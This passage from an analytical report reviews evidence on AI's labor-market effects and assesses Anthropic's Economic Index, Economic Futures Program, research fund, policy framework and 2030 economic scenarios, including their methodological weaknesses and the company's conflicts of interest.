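That is a large effect for a technology that was still new in most workplaces, and there are reasons to doubt it. The effect was largest among low-paid workers, at 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners showed no significant change. Yet Index data show little use of Claude in low-paid work. An occupation's average pay can also drop because the mix of people in it changes, even if no individual earns less.

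The exposure scores are also unreliable. Edlich and Slok cite survey research by Bick and others that found chat log data overcounts generic tasks such as editing and programming. They treat their scores as a lower bound for this reason, but mislabeled tasks can also put an occupation in the wrong group, and that error could go in either direction.

The payroll study found the reverse, with employment adjusting and base pay barely moving. The two results on jobs are compatible, because average employment across an occupation could easily hide a fall among its youngest workers. The results on pay are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result on pay is more credible because they used individual payroll records, although it leaves out bonuses.

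### Agents and job postings

These studies mostly measure exposure through what language models can do or through records of Claude's use, much of it chat. In late 2025 businesses began to rely much more on agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, searching files and using other software. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied agents through data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 400 models from many companies. They counted a model's response as agentic if it ended by calling an outside tool. Such responses accounted for 8.5% of the text OpenRouter processed in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later.

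OpenRouter's records don't identify which companies use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred exposure from the stock market. For each of 1,784 listed companies, they measured how closely its weekly share price followed the growth of agent use, after allowing for the market as a whole. They then looked at how many jobs each company advertised, using a sample of 34.8 million job postings.

Companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. Borri and colleagues also looked at the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's coding agent, on 29 September 2025. Posting growth at exposed companies was no different before the release, but was 4.73% lower in the six months after it. The fall was in non-senior jobs. Postings for senior jobs did not change significantly, and advertised wages did not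 drop. Once the researchers accounted for exposure to agents, exposure to AI use in general did not clearly predict postings.

The weak point is the measure of exposure, which comes from 26 weeks of share prices at a time, and share prices move for many reasons. Borri and colleagues did check it against company filings, and found that the more exposed companies were somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in the following months. The timing is also suspicious, because posting growth was already lower in October 2025, before most of the use of agents, when their share of OpenRouter traffic had risen to only 10.3%. Companies may have been acting on what they expected agents to do, but something else that affected the same companies could also have lowered posting growth.

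Borri and colleagues averaged Anthropic's observed exposure over the occupations each company recruits for, and found that it was only weakly related to changes in the company's postings. Two older measures did no better. An occupation's score is the same at a bank that has handed work to agents as at one that hasn't, and that difference may matter more than the mix of jobs.

### McCrory against Amodei

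In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay summarizing 18 months of the company's research. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and an update of the March analysis still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. But he found that hiring of young people into exposed jobs had weakened over the past year.

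He was reluctant to blame AI for all of it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, he pointed out that the US labor market had cooled more since 2022 than at any other time on record outside a recession. People looking for a first job suffer most when firms neither hire nor fire much.

McCrory attributed the calm to the unevenness of AI's abilities. There is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task, and complicated work still needs people with the expertise to direct the model and catch its mistakes. On this view, AI makes skilled workers more valuable. This contradicts Amodei's January description of AI as a general substitute for labor, at least for today's AI, and fits much better with his May remarks about the remaining 10% of a job.

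They also disagree about the near future, but less than it appears. In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now." Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. A jump in unemployment in early 2027 would fit Amodei's forecast and prove McCrory wrong, while a jump in 2029 would fit both forecasts. Lichtenberg goes too far in concluding that the data undermines the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario, because data up to mid-2026 can only rule out the earliest dates.

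McCrory's explanation is also a reason not to assume the calm will last. If jobs are safe because AI can't do their last few tasks, they are safe only until it can, as Gans and Goldfarb's argument also implies. The figures could therefore stay steady for several years and then change suddenly. McCrory named two signs to watch for: unemployment in exposed occupations diverging from unemployment in other occupations, and human expertise starting to matter less when people work with agents. He also accepted that AI that automates innovation could cause something like the upheaval Amodei fears, though not soon.

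More recent evidence from companies fits the pattern of weak hiring. For *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, Anthropic researchers interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These businesses are Anthropic's customers, and the reasons they give are hard to check.

Anthropic has seen the same thing among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of its technical hires, even as the company tripled in size within a year. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. An AI developer is hardly a typical employer, and researchers told the Guardian they had doubts about the report's motives and framing, with a stock market listing expected soon, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic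 Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

### Rich and poor countries

Anthropic has also used the Economic Index to compare countries. In September 2025, it introduced the AI Usage Index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population (Anthropic, 2025). A country with 3% of the use and 1.5% of the working-age population scores 2, meaning that its use per working-age person is twice the world average. Israel and Singapore had the highest scores. The US accounted for 21.6% of all use, more than any other country.

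Richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per head went with about 0.7% more use per head, so a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per head. It suggested that if AI's benefits are largest in rich countries, living standards around the world could diverge, as they did after electrification. McCrory later made the same point to the Financial Times.

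Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalyzed the January 2026 report's published data on 114 countries, letting the relationship between GDP per head and use vary by income. In the 38 middle-income countries, 1% more GDP per head was associated with 0.44% more use, compared with 0.76% in poor countries and 0.63% in rich ones. Poland, at the top of the middle group, has about four times the GDP per working-age person of South Africa, at the bottom. Poland's use should therefore be 2.7 times South Africa's by Anthropic's estimate, but 1.9 times by Strauss's.

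Strauss also argued that Anthropic was too sure of its estimate of 0.7, which had a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.77. When Strauss allowed for differences between the income groups, the interval widened to between 0.33 and 0.74. That still includes 0.7, so the reanalysis makes the global estimate less certain without showing it to be wrong.

His more important objection is that the data can't support a prediction about living standards. It shows where people use Claude at one point in time. Predicting that incomes will diverge would also require an estimate of how much that use raises productivity in each country, which Anthropic hadn't made. This objection is right, although Anthropic had presented divergence only as a possibility.

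Strauss then overinterprets the data in the other direction. He takes the figure of 0.44 as a sign that middle-income countries are adopting AI more than their wealth predicts, and as more reason to expect adoption to converge. But a flatter slope only means that income makes less difference among those countries. It doesn't show that their use is higher than expected, and data from a single period can't show whether they are catching up. The data also leaves out China and counts only Claude, so a country whose people prefer other models will look like a slow adopter. Repeated surveys of all AI use in each country would be a better basis for either prediction.

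## The Economic Futures Program, its research fund and the policy proposals

Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program in June 2025, partly to fund outside research on topics its logs don't cover, such as wages and hiring. The program had three parts: research grants, policy forums, and a plan to turn the Index into a dataset that tracks AI use over time.

### Small grants and two symposia

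Anthropic offered economists, data scientists and PhD students grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credit and advice on analyzing the Index data. In return, it asked them to share their findings within six months. According to Anthropic's launch statement, the first awards were due in mid-August. That autumn the company committed $10 million to expanding the program.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a list of grant recipients. The program's page and the July 2026 announcement that ended the small grants contain no names. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many grants the company made, what the recipients published, or whether their conclusions differed from those of other economists.

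Applicants to the policy symposiums sent briefs of two or three pages on ideas a government could adopt within 18 months, and Anthropic invited the best applicants to present. It held the first symposium with Georgetown University in Washington in September 2025. The second, at the London School of Economics that November, was for more than a hundred people from government, universities and civil society, according to Anthropic. Sarah Heck told Albergotti that she wanted the program to be as "politically agnostic" as possible.

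Anthropic also formed a group of academic advisers, the Economic Advisory Council, in April 2025. Verdict, a business news site, lists eight founding members: Tyler Cowen, Oeindrila Dube, John Horton, Anton Korinek, John List, Ioana Marinescu, Tomas Philipson and Silvana Tenreyro. Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council*, gives the number as ten. Korinek described the council's work as guiding research and giving feedback on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact.

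### From hosting ideas to making recommendations

In October 2025 the company collected nine policy ideas in *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) and sorted them by how severe the disruption might be. Most came from named outsiders:

- Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, wanted to pay $10,000 a year to employers who create formal trainee positions.
- Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning proposed aid for workers displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year and modeled on a US program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.
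- Lee Lockwood and Korinek proposed studying taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

Anthropic wrote that the ideas "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions", though it had long argued for one of them, faster permits for data centers and power lines.

Eight months later, Anthropic made recommendations in its own name. Its Economic Policy Framework set out what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment. The unemployment rate at the time was 4.3%.

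- **About 5%, with many people having to change jobs:** capital accounts, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, and tax credits for firms that retrain workers and keep them on.
- **About 10%:** longer unemployment insurance, support for hard-hit industries, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out.
- **Above historical peaks:** lasting income support, more public money for work such as teaching and care, and possibly a basic income, public stakes in AI companies and new taxes.

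Anthropic wants some measures in every case, including better official statistics and a government unit that watches for AI's effects on the economy. It also wants the government to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their products and how that use affects the workforce. If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm.

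Several of these ideas had appeared in the October collection. In 2025 Anthropic listed token taxes among the responses to moderate disruption, but in 2026 it mentioned levies on AI use only for unprecedented unemployment, and said it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case. Huamani's headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (2026), therefore overstates what is in the framework. It better fits Amodei's essay from the same day, which suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

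### How three of the instruments would work

A capital account is an investment account that the government opens for a citizen. The US already has such accounts for children, with some money put in at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults starting work and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, people who own shares would get some of that income back.

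However, the accounts would grow slowly. At a return of 6% a year, $5,000 would grow to about $6,700 after five years and $16,000 after twenty. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon, and argues that the government should therefore start them early.

Under wage insurance, when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Anthropic doesn't propose a rate, but if the scheme covered half the gap, someone who went from $70,000 to $50,000 would receive an extra $10,000 a year. That makes it easier to accept the new job instead of holding out for a better one. Anthropic cites a US study in which wage insurance paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, along with less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. Wage insurance also depends on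 other jobs being available.

Anthropic's main proposal for 10% unemployment is to extend unemployment insurance. Since 1970, a federal program has lengthened benefits in states with high unemployment, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state. It cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. If unemployment rose beyond historical peaks, payments would gradually move toward a common minimum, because it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former clerk when neither has worked for years.

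### Fewer and larger grants

Anthropic announced the $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund with the framework and published the details in July 2026. The fund will mainly support projects costing $5 million to $30 million and won't directly fund anything under $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits experienced in large field experiments can apply. Individual researchers can lead a project only through an institution.

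Anthropic gave the fund five priorities: how firms introduce AI at work, retraining and job placement, income support, ownership stakes for workers, and public investment. It explained that it could do the most good with large projects and had struggled to manage many small grants at once.

The larger sums allow research that nobody could do for $50,000. Anthropic suggests a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand selected job programs to see how well they would work in a crisis. It also suggests paying people enough to live on for a long period and studying their families, wellbeing and use of time as well as their work.

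The change is worse for small, fast studies. Much of the best evidence on AI and jobs so far has come from a few economists analyzing existing records, and the 2025 grants suited that kind of work. A PhD student with such an idea now needs an institution to include it in a proposal for at least $1 million. Anthropic says it is interested in partners that could run a program of small pilots, which might partly make up for this.

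The research focus has also changed. Anthropic's first questions, in 2025, were about what AI was doing to jobs, whereas the fund's priorities are mostly about how to respond. Anthropic still welcomes proposals on other subjects, but independent measurement of the harm is no longer central to what it funds.

In late November 2026, four months after the agenda appeared, Anthropic's *Economic Futures* page listed the priorities but no awards. The company does not appear to have announced any elsewhere, although it had promised in June to share news of a first pilot soon.

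By then Anthropic had proposed a much larger fund. In October, it said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune reported in June, 5% would be worth about $48 billion, roughly 240 times the size of the research fund. Anthropic said the money might be used to address labor disruption, for example, because "bolder approaches may be needed". It would own the fund outright but has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

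### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models how much disruption AI might cause by 2030. The paper divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of their instances in which people actually use AI. In the extreme scenario these shares are 50% and 60%, so AI has a part in 30% of the economy's work.

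They then choose how much AI raises productivity on that work, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office jobs, are directly exposed. People who lose those jobs mostly have to find work elsewhere, and the harder that is, the higher unemployment goes.

The model draws on the Index for its starting point. Korinek and colleagues take observed exposure as the measure of what AI can affect in 2026, and they use the Index's automation labels as a guide to how often AI replaces workers. The doubts about those labels therefore carry over. The values for 2030 matter more, though, and they are assumptions. This is what they produce:

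| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

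Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers led to results close to the substantial scenario.

In the extreme scenario, workers get 45% of an economy that is about a third larger, so their total earnings are about what they would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), and owners of capital get the whole gain. Cognitive workers' wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been, while wages in other occupations are about a third higher.

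Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would offset cognitive workers' losses. But the result depends on the assumptions. In one variant, AI spreads only as far as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and investors find it harder to add capital. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84% of the extra GDP.

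These results also show a weakness in the Economic Policy Framework, which relies mainly on the unemployment rate to decide when to act. In the substantial scenario, labor's share of income falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Yet unemployment is only 4.6%, which would put the country in the framework's mildest case. Even the extreme scenario's 11.9% is closer to the framework's temporary-support case than to the roughly 25% of the Great Depression. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and labor's share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

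#### What economists made of it

The model's most serious omission is falling demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, so the businesses they bought from may cut jobs too. Nolan (2026) drew attention to this in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce such a spiral. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, so a fall in their spending could push unemployment well above 11.9%. The model also leaves out government policy, which could reduce unemployment, and advances in robotics, which could threaten the jobs that displaced workers move into.

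Other economists think growth on the scale of the extreme scenario is unlikely. Nolan reports that Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismissed predictions of double-digit growth over the next decade. Moll, who had commented on a draft of Anthropic's model, argued that such growth would require automation to spread far faster than it ever has and people to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. He suspects that AI insiders are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy. These objections don't rule out the extreme scenario, because one year of 15% growth is a weaker claim than a decade of it, but the scenario would face the same obstacles.

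People at Anthropic differ on how much AI will raise economic growth. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth* (2026). Charles Jones, one of the model's authors, expects only a modest effect in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

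*What will our economic future look like?* also includes reviewers' objections that Anthropic had not yet addressed, but does not attribute them to individual economists. The reviewers included Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Some reviewers questioned whether the exposed occupations will shrink at all, and others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up research.

### Paying for research into its own product

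Anthropic is paying people to study the harms of technology it sells. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), it filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, eight days after announcing the Public Benefit Fund. The company measures AI's effects, chooses which remedies to test and recommends remedies to the government. At each step it could favor its own interests, even unintentionally.

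It isn't obvious which way this would bias the work. Predictions of mass job losses make the product sound powerful, which may attract investors, but they also invite taxes and regulation. OpenAI has much the same commercial interests, yet its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, disagreed with Amodei in June 2025, saying his company had seen no evidence of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Readers therefore can't correct for Anthropic's interests by assuming it always exaggerates or always understates the danger.

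The conflict of interest is clearest in the policy proposals. Taxpayers would pay for most of what Anthropic recommends now, while AI companies would face levies only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels. Anthropic also wants capital accounts to be able to hold stakes in AI companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that they can now hold only index funds. Anthropic doesn't say whether AI companies would donate the shares or the accounts would buy them. If the accounts bought them, a government program would add to demand for Anthropic's stock. But Anthropic also proposes reporting duties for itself and says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of the cost of redistribution.

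The research has some safeguards. Outside institutions will run the experiments the fund pays for. Anyone can reanalyze the Index data or rerun the scenarios with different assumptions, and Anthropic wants grant recipients to share results publicly at key stages.

Although Anthropic wants early results, the fund's research agenda doesn't guarantee researchers the right to publish unwelcome ones. Anthropic gave that guarantee to the outside groups in its 2026 data pilot. The agenda also doesn't specify who will choose the winning proposals or whether any judges will come from outside the company.

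The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of Anthropic's board, provides some independent oversight. Its members hold no shares in the company, and Quartz (2026) reports that they are chosen independently of management and investors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026 and will advise on economic research, according to Anthropic. But the company has not described any role for the trust in awarding grants.

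Some of Anthropic's outside advisers have also joined its staff. Korinek moved there from the advisory council, and *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (Horsley, 2026) gives his title as head of transformative AI economic studies. Anthropic also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was on the trust when Bernanke joined, as its chief global affairs officer. Anthropic's framework cites three papers Korinek co-wrote, so the company's policy proposals and its economic model rest partly on the same person's work. Hiring experts is not improper, and Korinek was working on these questions long before he joined.

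Anthropic could address much of the objection to the fund by having an outside panel choose the projects, guaranteeing researchers the right to publish, and listing every award. These steps would not resolve the conflict of interest in its policy proposals. Legislators have good reason to treat the framework as they would any company's proposals for its own industry, and to ask who would pay for each measure and when.
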